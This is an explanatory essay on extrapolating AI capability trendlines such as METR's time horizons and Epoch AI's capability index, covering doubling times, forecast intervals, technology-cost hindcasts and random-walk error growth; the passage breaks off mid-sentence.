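# Extrapolating trends in AI capability: when a trendline is the best forecast and when noise defeats it

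## What an AI capability trendline is and what extrapolating it assumes

A trendline is a simple curve fitted to past measurements over time, usually a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Extrapolation means extending it beyond the last measurement to make a forecast. AI forecasters routinely plot the test scores of successive models against their release dates, draw a line through the points and extend it to predict scores one or five years ahead. The two most discussed trendlines are one from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, and the other from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress.

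Suppose a model can handle software tasks that take a skilled person 5 hours, and this length has been doubling every 7 months. A year contains 12/7, or about 1.7, doublings, so the expected length a year from now is 5 × 2^(12/7), or about 16 hours, which is two working days. With the same starting length and method but a doubling time of 4 months, the year contains three doublings and the forecast is 40 hours, a full working week. After two years, the forecasts are about 54 hours and 320 hours.

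These inputs are close to real ones. The table METR (2026) published in January lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. Fits to the same data give doubling times from about 3 to about 7 months, depending on which years they include.

### Doubling times and logarithmic scales

If a quantity starts at $h_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, its value after $t$ months is

$$h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \log_2 h(t) = \log_2 h_0 + t/d.$$

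The second form is a straight line with slope $1/d$, which is why people draw exponential growth on a logarithmic axis. On such an axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 hour to 2 is as long as the step from 8 to 16.

Errors become multiples too, so "a factor of 2 either way" around 5 hours means anything from 2.5 to 10. For some questions, an error of that size matters little. For example, the model above needs about five doublings to reach a working month (167 hours), which take 35 months at the slower rate and 20 at the faster one. If the true starting value is 2.5 hours and not 5, it gets there one doubling time later, a delay of about 7 months at the slower rate or 4 at the faster one. An error in the slope matters more here, because the two rates give dates 15 months apart.

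Equal distances on the chart need not be equal steps in ability, though. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, letting a task's difficulty for an AI vary flexibly with its length. They found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

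### How METR builds a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering and machine learning, ranging from one-second multiple-choice questions to 30-hour projects. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and recorded how long each attempt took. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful human times, except for 21 tasks without usable human runs, whose lengths the researchers estimated.

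Next the models tried the same tasks, about eight times each, and every run counted as a success or a failure. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and for each model the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 100% and 0%, to describe the fall:

$$p(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $\beta$ sets how steeply success drops, and $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, the figure usually quoted. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is one half. The same curve gives the 80% time horizon. Setting $p$ to 0.8 and solving for $t$ gives $h \cdot (1/4)^{1/\beta}$, as METR (2026) explains in a March note on its modelling assumptions. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so the imaginary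 5-hour model would have an 80% horizon of only 50 to 75 minutes.

The researchers used release dates only in the last step, when they regressed the logarithm of each model's horizon on the model's release date by ordinary least squares. This gave a doubling time of 207 days over 2019 to early 2025. Nothing in the earlier steps pushes the horizons towards a straight line, so any regularity in the chart comes from the data.

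A time horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a human, not how long an AI can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Their chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a 2-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on each 2-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

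### How Epoch AI combines benchmarks

Most benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) are useless for a long trendline because they saturate. Within a few years, sometimes months, models solve so much of the test that it no longer distinguishes between them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) proposed combining many short-lived tests into one scale, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this method to give each model a single score.

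The trick is overlap. If some models took both an old test and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is, and a model that took only the new test becomes comparable with one that took only the old. Formally, Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ a slope that sets how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own level. Two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the scale, show what the slope does. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one. Epoch AI estimates all three sets of numbers together from the benchmark results alone, with no input about dates or computing power.

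The ECI's units are arbitrary: Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It treats equal differences in score as equal gains, so it plots the index on a linear axis. A straight line on that axis still corresponds to exponential growth in METR's time horizon. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched. Old scores can change when new results arrive, because the fit uses all the data at once.

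The ECI partly depends on the time horizon, since Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists METR's time horizons among the index's inputs. The overlap may be small because the index includes dozens of other tests, but agreement between the two trendlines is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if the measures were independent.

### An interval for the slope is not an interval for the forecast

Kwa and colleagues gave their doubling time a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Extrapolating a year from the same 5 hours gives 23 hours if the doubling time is 166 days and 14 hours if it is 240. This is a narrow range around the central value of 17 hours.

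It is also the wrong range for anyone who wants to know what next year's best model will score. The confidence interval concerns the average rate over the period in the fit. A forecast interval has to cover a single future value, and that value has its own reasons to miss the line. For a straight line through $n$ models the textbook formulas are, with $x$ for release date and $s$ for the typical scatter of the (logarithmic) scores around the line,

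$$\text{error of the line at } x^*: \; s\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n} + \tfrac{(x^*-\bar x)^2}{\sum (x_i-\bar x)^2}}, \qquad \text{error of a new score at } x^*: \; s\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{n} + \tfrac{(x^*-\bar x)^2}{\sum (x_i-\bar x)^2}}.$$

The two formulas differ only in the 1 under the second square root, which doesn't shrink as data is added. With a thousand past models, we could estimate the line almost exactly, but the next model would still land above or below it. Both formulas also assume that the scatter is independent from one model to the next and that the same line continues.

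The starting score also matters if the forecaster starts from the latest model. In a note for METR (2026) on the time horizon paper's limitations, one of the paper's main authors put the usual error of a single horizon at about a factor of 2 in each direction. That error alone means the 17-hour estimate could be anywhere from 8.5 to 34 hours.

Published ranges do not always make clear which uncertainties they include. Kwa and colleagues projected when AI would reach a one-month horizon and gave an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030 (the paper's introduction gives mid-2031 as the later date). They calculated the interval by perturbing their data 10,000 times and refitting the line each time. It leaves out future changes in the trend and doubt about whether the tasks resemble real work, which the paper says account for most of the authors' uncertainty. The interval is therefore best read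 as an estimate of when the current trendline reaches one month. The authors warn that real forecasts will err by more.

A modest error in the slope also becomes a large forecast error after a few years. Ho and colleagues estimated that frontier models gain 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They projected the score three years ahead and converted it into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks, the top more than eleven times the bottom.

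### Noise, jumps and breaks

A new score can deviate from the trendline for different reasons. Suppose a developer releases a model every six months, and the first three have horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours. The drift, or average change per period, is one doubling per release. The fourth model would score 8 hours if the trend continued, but it scores 16.

Perhaps the test happened to contain tasks that suited this model, and its true horizon is 8. An error that comes from the test is called measurement noise. Perhaps the model really did jump two doublings because a good idea arrived early, and later models will build on it at the usual pace. An irregularity in progress itself is called process noise. Or perhaps the developer has found a way to gain two doublings with every release from now on. That would be a trend break, which is a lasting change in the slope or level of a trend.

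| Explanation of the fourth score | True horizon, release 4 | Expected, release 5 | Expected, release 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement noise | 8 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours |
| Process noise | 16 hours | 32 hours | 64 hours |
| Trend break | 16 hours | 64 hours | 256 hours |

Depending on the explanation, the same four scores lead to forecasts for the sixth model that differ by a factor of eight. An ordinary least-squares line through the scores gives 79 hours, which matches none of the explanations. Retesting the fourth model on fresh tasks would expose measurement noise, but it would not distinguish process noise from a trend break, because the fourth model's capability is the same in both cases. That requires results from later models, and even then the distinction is partly a matter of judgement. A big jump whose gains persist looks like a break in level if such jumps are rare, and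 like ordinary process noise if they happen every other year.

### The extrapolation as an argument

A forecast from a trendline looks like a calculation. It is better to treat it as an argument whose conclusion is that some event will happen around some date, and whose premises are these:

1. (Precision) The scores are precise enough.
2. (Slope) The fitted slope reflects progress, and not noise or the choice of window.
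3. (Continuation) What produced the slope will continue.
4. (Relevance) The projected score tells us about the event we care about.

How precise the scores must be depends on the question. METR's limitations note points out that the long-run slope barely changes whether GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a horizon of half a second or 3 seconds. Ranking two models released in the same month requires far more precise scores. Kwa and colleagues were more confident in their slope than in any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons together and has little effect on the slope.

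Reliable scores can still yield a poor slope, because the slope also depends on which year the forecaster starts the fit, which models they count as frontier and what shape of curve they choose. The opening example shows how much the slope affects the forecast.

Extrapolating a trendline assumes that the trend will continue. The data can't show that it will, because the line plots scores against release dates, which only stand in for growing computing power, new training methods and everything else that changed the scores. Ho and colleagues ran a hindcast, a forecast that uses only the data available at an earlier date and is then checked against what followed. They chose September 2024 as a worst-case cutoff. A line fitted to the data up to that date slightly underestimated the next year's scores, probably because developers began using reasoning models, which work through a problem at length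 before they answer.

In a more recent example, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, and was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused it. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take much of the analysis on trust. If METR is right, a trendline fitted to data from 2024 and most of 2025 reflects a mix of causes that has since changed.

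Someone who only wants to predict next year's ECI score can ignore Relevance. But most people who cite these charts want to know something else, such as when AI will be able to do a researcher's job, and for them Relevance may be the weakest assumption. METR's November 2026 update gives a reason to doubt it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task that requires judgement and has no automatic check, its staff found none of the designs useful.

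## When a trendline is the best forecast available

A trendline is often the best forecast available even when nobody has a good explanation of what will keep the trend going. Ho and colleagues' trendline from September 2024 came close to the next year's scores without any information about reasoning models. A forecaster who had instead listed the known sources of progress and estimated how much more each would contribute could easily have missed reasoning models, the source that mattered most.

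### Why a total can be steadier than its parts

AI progress comes from faster chips, larger budgets, new training methods and many small engineering fixes. Suppose $n$ independent innovations contribute equally, on average, to a year's progress, and the standard deviation of each contribution is as large as its average. The standard deviation of the year's total, as a share of its average, is then $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 100% with one innovation and 10% with a hundred. The total from a hundred innovations is therefore fairly predictable, even though nobody could forecast any one of them.

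Real innovations are not independent, since many of them need the same chips and the same investors. If every pair has correlation $\rho$, the share becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}.$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, a hundred innovations give 33% scatter, about as much as nine independent ones, and adding more can't bring it below 32%. So having many contributors makes a trend steady only to the extent that they can fail separately.

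Developers' effort also makes overall progress steadier. When one approach slows down, they move people and money to another, and in a growing field they have more of both each year. A forecaster who studies the approaches one by one will tend to see the current ones running out but miss their replacements, which nobody has invented yet. But the trend may depend on effort continuing to grow.

### Luck and selection

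A straight line in the past could also be luck. A fragile field that needs one breakthrough a year, and has an 80% chance of getting it, would produce an unbroken five-year record 33% of the time. A sturdier field, with a 98% chance each year, would do so 90% of the time. Five good years therefore favour the sturdy explanation by less than 3 to 1, and twenty would favour it by about 58 to 1. METR's series goes back to a model from 2019, and seven good years favour the sturdy explanation by about 4 to 1.

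Selection is a worse problem. If an analyst looks through a hundred fragile fields and publishes only the 33 with unbroken records, readers can't use those records to judge whether the fields are sturdy. People share charts because the points fall on a line, so some of this selection has surely happened with AI.

Researchers can answer both worries by testing extrapolation on many trends, including untidy ones, and scoring the forecasts on data the forecaster did not use.

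### Hindcasts on 62 technologies

The best-known test of this kind is by Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They gathered yearly data on the inflation-adjusted unit cost and the production of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over spans of 10 to 39 years. For each technology they ran hindcasts of the cost from every possible past date, using six formulas. The two that matter most here are

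$$\text{Moore's law: } y = B e^{-mt}, \qquad \text{Wright's law: } y = B x^{-w},$$

where $y$ is unit cost, $t$ is time and $x$ is cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. Moore's law, in this generalised form, is just a trendline on a logarithmic scale. Wright's law is a simple causal theory, which people usually interpret as learning by doing.

In Nagy and colleagues' comparison, Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. More elaborate formulas did worse. One that combined time with cumulative production fitted the past well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.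 Another, which combined cumulative with annual production, was less accurate at long range, which they attributed to its extra parameter. Among the remaining formulas, errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production, and Moore's law, which relates it to time, perform almost equally well because cumulative production itself tends to grow exponentially. Devendra Sahal had proposed this explanation, and Nagy and colleagues confirmed it, finding roughly exponential growth, $x = A e^{gt}$, in nearly all their data. Substituting this into Wright's law gives Moore's law, with $w = m/g$. For example, if cost falls at a rate of $m = 0.10$ a year and cumulative production grows at $g = 0.20$, then $w = 0.5$, and each doubling of production cuts the cost by 29%. Doublings take about three and a half years, and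 Moore's law also gives a 29% fall over that time. The two laws disagree only once production stops growing exponentially at the same rate. If its growth rate halved, Wright's law would halve the rate at which costs fall, while Moore's law would leave it unchanged.

A line against release dates can therefore forecast AI progress well, provided that the causes of progress keep growing at their old rate.

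The study only partly escapes the selection problem. The researchers used every dataset they could find, so they did not select for straight trendlines. But they needed at least ten years of data without gaps, which excluded any technology that manufacturers abandoned sooner. They note that annual production rarely fell in their sample. The result therefore applies to technologies whose production keeps growing. AI is one today, but applying the result to a forecast for 2036 assumes that AI production will still be growing then.

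*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews the decade of research that followed at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET). The group still builds time-series models of performance curves, and part of that work, *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), examines how quickly forecast errors grow. In August 2026, members of the group extended the approach from how good technologies become to how widely they spread. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that solar power will produce about 85 petawatt-hours a year in 2050, with a 90% interval from 18 to 290. Despite this wide interval, the paper concludes that the most aggressive scenarios from the main climate and energy bodies are too pessimistic about solar. INET Oxford has since announced a programme that will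 also cover the spread and performance of AI.

### Trendlines against experts

Experts know things that a trendline leaves out, such as which projects have funding and which designs are about to fail. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested whether this knowledge helps. They collected earlier expert cost forecasts for six energy technologies and generated others from the data available at various past dates, using four methods that follow either Moore's or Wright's law. They then compared both kinds with the costs observed in 2019.

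The trend-based methods' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their median forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. The experts' ranges for 2030 were also generally narrower, which suggests overconfidence. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) also reports expert overconfidence, drawing on earlier reviews. Experts can also change their minds quickly. Wind specialists surveyed in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be half what a survey had predicted five years earlier, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*.

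The evidence covers only six technologies, which share policies and markets and so amount to fewer than six independent tests. No forecast covered more than ten years. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from one author's research centre, repeats the authors' warning against concluding that models beat experts in general.

I give equal weight to Meng and colleagues' finding that, for five of the six technologies, both the trend-based and the expert forecasts were too pessimistic because costs fell faster than predicted. They suspect that widespread policies, along with social and market forces, caused structural change across the energy sector. The past trend did not continue, but the experts did not foresee the change either, so a trendline can be wrong and still be the best forecast available.

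Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) made a larger but cruder comparison of published forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. Of the nine attributes they scored, only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were the most accurate overall, but events forecast by experts were the most likely to happen at all. The researchers conclude that experts are better at judging whether something will happen, while quantitative methods are better for predicting when.

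One of them, Carie Mullins, described the data more fully in a 2012 report for the US Defense Department. Her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and managed to check 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Six of the eight forecasting methods beat a random guess, and forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion.

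The forecasters were not answering the same questions, which weakens this evidence. People extrapolate where someone has kept good records, which may go with predictable technologies, and experts are left to forecast the rest. *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, a 2019 post by Luke Muehlhauser for the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, lists further problems with studies of old forecasts. Many forecasts are too vague to score, the facts needed to check them are hard to find, and forecasters rarely said how confident they were. He found that Fye and colleagues' study and others like it had many of these problems.

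Some older forecasts suggest that a visible trend improves accuracy. Albright (2002) reviewed a set of technology forecasts from 1967 and judged about 80% of those about computers and communication correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. He credits trends of rising capability and falling cost that people could already see in 1967. His explanation is retrospective, but the forecasters made their predictions in advance, so nobody could select only the trends that later continued.

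### Simple methods, complex methods and damped trends

The standard evidence for choosing an extrapolation method comes from the M competitions, a series of forecasting contests named after the statistician Spyros Makridakis. Entrants receive the early part of thousands of data series and forecast the rest, which the organisers have kept back.

Simple methods did well in the first three contests, according to INSEAD Knowledge. The results of the fourth, M4, which had 100,000 series, were more mixed. SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020) reports that all six entries using machine learning alone did worse than a benchmark that averages three simple statistical methods. But the winner, a hybrid of statistics and machine learning, beat that benchmark by close to 10%, and *The M4 Competition*, the organisers' account, reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were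 combinations of mostly statistical approaches. A 10% advantage is valuable to a company that manages inventory, but it is small compared with the factor of 2 by which a single time horizon can be wrong.

The benchmark itself is of more interest here, because only one of its three methods extends the recent trend in a straight line. A second ignores the trend and projects the latest level. The third damps the trend, so that each step is smaller than the last. If the current level is $\ell$ and the current trend is $b$ per period, the damped forecast $k$ periods ahead is

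$$\ell + (\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^k)\,b, \qquad 0 < \phi < 1.$$

Suppose a time horizon doubles once per period and $\phi = 0.9$. After five periods, a straight line on the logarithmic scale gives five doublings, or a factor of 32. The damped trend gives 3.7 doublings, or a factor of 13, and never exceeds 9 doublings however far ahead we forecast. The average of the three methods gives 2.9 doublings, or a factor of about 7.

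I think the contests are good evidence for keeping the method simple and averaging several forecasts, but weak evidence for any particular amount of damping in AI trendlines. The M4 series came mostly from business and economics, where a burst of growth often fades within a few periods. The hindcasts on technology costs are closer to the AI case, and in Meng and colleagues' study the undamped trends already predicted too little progress.

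### Tasks that AI systems cannot yet do

Everything so far concerns quantities that already have a history. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI systems already do at some minimal level. He thinks it misleads for tasks they cannot do at all, or do very poorly, and he expects those tasks to account for most of AI's future economic value.

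Suppose the success rate on a type of task starts at 0.1%, and the odds of success multiply by about 7.4 every year (a steady rise of 2 in the log-odds). The yearly success rates are then 0.1%, 0.7%, 5%, 29% and 75%. On a test with 100 tasks, the expected scores for the first two years round to 0 and 1, and a straight line through them wouldn't reach 100 for about a century. By the third or fourth year, the scores have risen enough to estimate a trend.

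Erdil's historical evidence is a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng set out what AI could and could not do. It omits question answering, programming, mathematics and image generation, the abilities people talked about by 2025. Erdil sees the same problem in a 2024 forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu took the 20% of tasks then exposed to language models, assumed that automation would be profitable for 23% of those, and applied a cost saving of about 15%. Erdil accepts this as an estimate for slightly better language models, but objects that ten years of progress will increase the number of tasks AI can do.

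METR's time horizon avoids part of the difficulty. Models rarely complete month-long projects, but task length puts those projects on the same scale as tasks that models can do, so the trendline can be extended to estimate when models will complete them. This works if long tasks are hard for the same reasons as shorter ones. It doesn't help with other kinds of work, such as the evaluation designs that METR's staff found useless, because scores that are all zero give no trend to extrapolate.

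For such tasks, Erdil would reason from the human brain. Judging by the brain, about 10^15 operations per second are enough to run a human-level mind, and about 10^24 operations and a lifetime of data are enough to train one. He argues that developers can already supply this much compute and data for most tasks, but lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found such an algorithm, and thermodynamic limits imply that it did so with far fewer than 10^45 operations.

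He assumes that the amount of computation developers need for their own search is equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude between what they have used so far, at most about 10^30, and 10^45. If their cumulative use grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover 3 of those 15 orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% to allow for doubt about the model.

The answer depends heavily on an upper bound that might be far too high. With a bound of 10^40 the chance before halving is 30%, and with 10^35 it is 60%. Erdil concedes that there is no easy way to narrow the range. He also says that developers could make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power, which should raise the probability, though he cannot say by how much. The thousandfold growth is itself a projection, so the method still relies on extrapolation, but of computing power instead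 of test scores, and the record there may be better.

Erdil persuades me that a trendline can't show that AI will remain unable to do something. But his method is too imprecise to predict when AI will be able to do it. It is best used to keep some probability on AI gaining abilities that no current chart measures.

### When to prefer the trendline

On this evidence, a trendline is the best available approximation when:

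1. AI systems already do part of what the score measures, and their scores are well clear of both 0% and 100%.
2. Many innovations feed the total, and they can fail separately.
3. The effort behind the trend will probably keep growing about as fast as before.
4. The record is at least as long as the forecast, and hindcasts on similar data have come out well.
5. The forecaster chose the measure because it bears on the question, and not because the points lined up.

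The first half of condition 4 is a rule of thumb. METR's time horizon meets these conditions reasonably well for a forecast one or two years ahead. A ten-year forecast fails condition 4, and nobody knows whether it meets condition 3.

When a condition fails, the forecaster should trust the trendline less, but that does not make a causal model more reliable. A causal model should replace the trendline only if it is based on something easier to predict than progress itself. Wright's law, for example, can forecast cost only from a forecast of production. A firm plan to stop building data centres would be a useful basis for a model because it would give a date when the inputs will depart from their past trend.

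The model also needs a measured effect, ideally from a case in which the supposed cause changed independently of the passage of time. Such cases are rare, but Lafond's review cites a study that treats the Second World War as one, because governments suddenly bought far more than before. Without such a case, modellers have to choose the model's structure largely by judgement. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of equipment for making hydrogen, shows that several defensible structures can give very different cost projections from the same learning rate.

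Finally, the model should beat the trendline in a hindcast, as some do. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a case in which equations from ecology, which represent technologies as interacting species, predicted more accurately than Moore's law. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a tested method for technologies with no cost history. Researchers asked experts to rate how complex and how customised a design was, which experts are good at judging, and took a learning rate from past technologies with similar ratings. For solar and wind power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs.

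METR's explanation for the speed-up at Anthropic, the use of AI in research, meets only some of these requirements. It includes an estimate of the effect, but outsiders cannot fully check it, and nobody has shown that a model that includes this cause would have forecast past progress better than a trendline. For now, I would give faster progress more probability because of this explanation, but I would not yet double the trendline's slope.

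## How quickly the error of a projected trend grows

A trendline can miss by a wide margin even when all four premises of the extrapolation (Precision, Slope, Continuation and Relevance) hold. Progress varies from year to year, and the forecaster has only a short record from which to estimate the average rate. These two facts set a minimum width for the forecast's range.

### The random walk with drift

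Let $y_i$ be the base-2 logarithm of a time horizon in year $i$, so that an increase of 1 is one doubling. The simplest model of progress that is steady on average but irregular from year to year is the random walk with drift:

$$y_i = y_{i-1} + \mu + n_i, \qquad n_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, K^2).$$

Each year, the series changes by the drift $\mu$ plus a random shock $n_i$ with mean zero and standard deviation $K$. The shocks are independent, but each one shifts the series permanently because each year's progress starts from where the previous year's ended. These shocks are the process noise described in the opening section.

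Suppose the record runs from $y_0$ to $y_m$, which gives $m$ yearly steps. To forecast $t$ years ahead, we start at the last score and add $t$ times the estimated drift $\hat\mu$, the average of the past steps. The actual value will be $y_m + \mu t$ plus the shocks that arrive in the meantime, so the error is

$$t(\mu - \hat\mu) + \sum_{i=m+1}^{m+t} n_i.$$

The sum contains $t$ independent shocks, so its variance is $tK^2$. The estimated drift is an average of $m$ steps, so its variance is $K^2/m$, and multiplying the drift by $t$ multiplies the variance by $t^2$. Past shocks tell us nothing about future ones, so the two variances simply add up:

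$$\text{error variance} = K^2\left(t + \frac{t^2}{m}\right).$$

Sampson published this result in 1991, and the Oxford group has based much of its technology forecasting work on it. The $t$ term comes from future noise, which no amount of past data can reduce. The $t^2/m$ term comes from error in the estimated drift, which shrinks as the record gets longer. Future noise contributes more until $t = m$, when the terms are equal, and error in the drift contributes more after that. This gives some support to the rule of thumb that the record should be at least as long as the forecast.

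### Why the first and last scores fix the drift

Written out, the average of the past steps is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{(y_1 - y_0) + (y_2 - y_1) + \dots + (y_m - y_{m-1})}{m} = \frac{y_m - y_0}{m}.$$

The scores between the first and last cancel out of the drift estimate. Four models with horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 16 hours give a drift of 4/3 doublings per release, and so would four with horizons of 1, 3, 12 and 16 hours. The middle scores affect only the estimate of $K$.

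If scores follow a random walk, ignoring those between the first and the last loses no information about the drift, because the last score already contains every earlier shock. But the method depends heavily on those two scores, so an error in the latest one shifts both the starting point of the forecast and its slope.

Testing more models each year doesn't help much either. Testing ten evenly spaced models a year instead of one gives ten times as many steps, but each step has a tenth of the yearly drift and a tenth of the yearly variance, so the error in the estimated yearly drift is the same. The extra models improve the estimate of $K$, but reducing the error in the drift requires more years of data.

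### A worked example

Suppose a record has $m = 7$ yearly steps, a drift of 2 doublings a year and noise of $K = 0.8$ doublings. The record length and drift roughly resemble METR's series, but the noise value is illustrative. With that much noise, growth is between 1.2 and 2.8 doublings in about two years out of three.

One year ahead, the standard error is $0.8\sqrt{1 + 1/7}$, or about 0.86 doublings. Five years ahead it is $0.8\sqrt{5 + 25/7}$, or about 2.3 doublings. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which at five years is 4.6 doublings, or a factor of 24.

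If the horizon is 5 hours today, the central forecast for five years ahead is 5,120 hours, about two and a half years of full-time work. The range runs from about 210 hours, a little over a working month, to about 123,000 hours, or about 60 working years.

| Years ahead | Central growth | Standard error (doublings) | 95% range, random walk | 95% range, line with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
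| 1 | 4 times | 0.86 | factor of 3.2 | factor of 3.1 |
| 2 | 16 times | 1.3 | factor of 5.7 | factor of 3.3 |
| 5 | 1,024 times | 2.3 | factor of 24 | factor of 4.5 |
| 10 | about 1 million times | 3.9 | factor of 210 | factor of 8 |

These figures assume that the forecaster knows $K$. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate it from the same seven steps, and the errors then follow Student's t distribution, which has thicker tails than the normal. The multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.45, and the five-year range grows to a factor of about 53 either way.

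### A straight line with independent errors

The last column of the table shows what happens if the forecaster fits a straight line by least squares and treats each year's deviation as independent of the others. The model is then

$$y_i = a + \mu i + e_i,$$

and an unusually good year has no lasting effect. The next score is expected back on the line. If a forecaster knew the line exactly, the forecast error would be as small at fifty years as at one, and the range in the table widens only because the line itself is uncertain.

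Both columns describe the same data. Eight scores from the example's random walk would typically scatter around a line fitted to them by about 0.65 doublings, and applying the forecast formula from the opening section to this scatter gives the ranges shown. The two models' ranges are nearly the same at one year, but by five years the random walk's range is more than five times as wide in each direction.

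The straight line looks more precise than it is, partly because least squares fits the slope to whatever path the random walk happened to take. This leaves little scatter around the line, so the slope's calculated standard error is only about 0.1 doublings a year, while the real error is about 0.3.

*Stochastic and deterministic trends*, a section of a forecasting textbook, shows the same contrast with real data on visitors to Australia. The deterministic trend and the random walk both estimate growth of 0.17 million visitors a year, but the random walk gives much wider prediction intervals. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, warns that prediction intervals tend to be too narrow, because forecasts of new data are often less accurate than the fit to old data suggests.

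The right statistical model for AI progress depends on whether shocks last. Process noise should accumulate, because later AI systems build on each jump, but measurement noise shouldn't. A series of AI scores probably contains both, and the noise that accumulates causes most of the error in long-range forecasts. The straight line would be the better model if progress returned to its trend after a shock, for instance if a jump this year only brought forward an advance that would otherwise have come next year.

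For technology costs, the evidence favours a model in which shocks accumulate, though not decisively. Lafond and colleagues ran several statistical checks on the relation between cost and cumulative production. The results generally supported this model, but the series were too short to settle the matter, and they did not test it rigorously. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk also forecast costs more accurately on average than a fitted line, especially at short range.

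### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the error formula on the unit costs of 53 technologies. For each technology, they took six consecutive years of data, estimated the drift and noise from the five yearly changes, and forecast every later year for which they had data, up to 20 years ahead. They repeated this after moving the six-year window forward one year at a time, which produced 6,391 forecasts in total.

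The yearly noise in the cost of DNA sequencing is about forty times the noise in the cost of milk, so the researchers made errors comparable by dividing each one by the noise they had estimated from the same six years. They also ran the procedure on simulated data to see how far the results could differ from theory by chance.

The squared errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as a random walk with independent shocks would produce. The researchers' remedy was autocorrelation, which here means that a good year tends to be followed by another good year:

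$$y_i - y_{i-1} = \mu + v_i + \theta v_{i-1}.$$

A shock $v_i$ now adds to the level when it arrives and adds a further $\theta v_i$ a year later, so its lasting effect is $(1+\theta)v_i$. The yearly changes look only moderately noisy, but they reinforce one another. For the same yearly $K$, the long-range variance is larger by a factor that approaches

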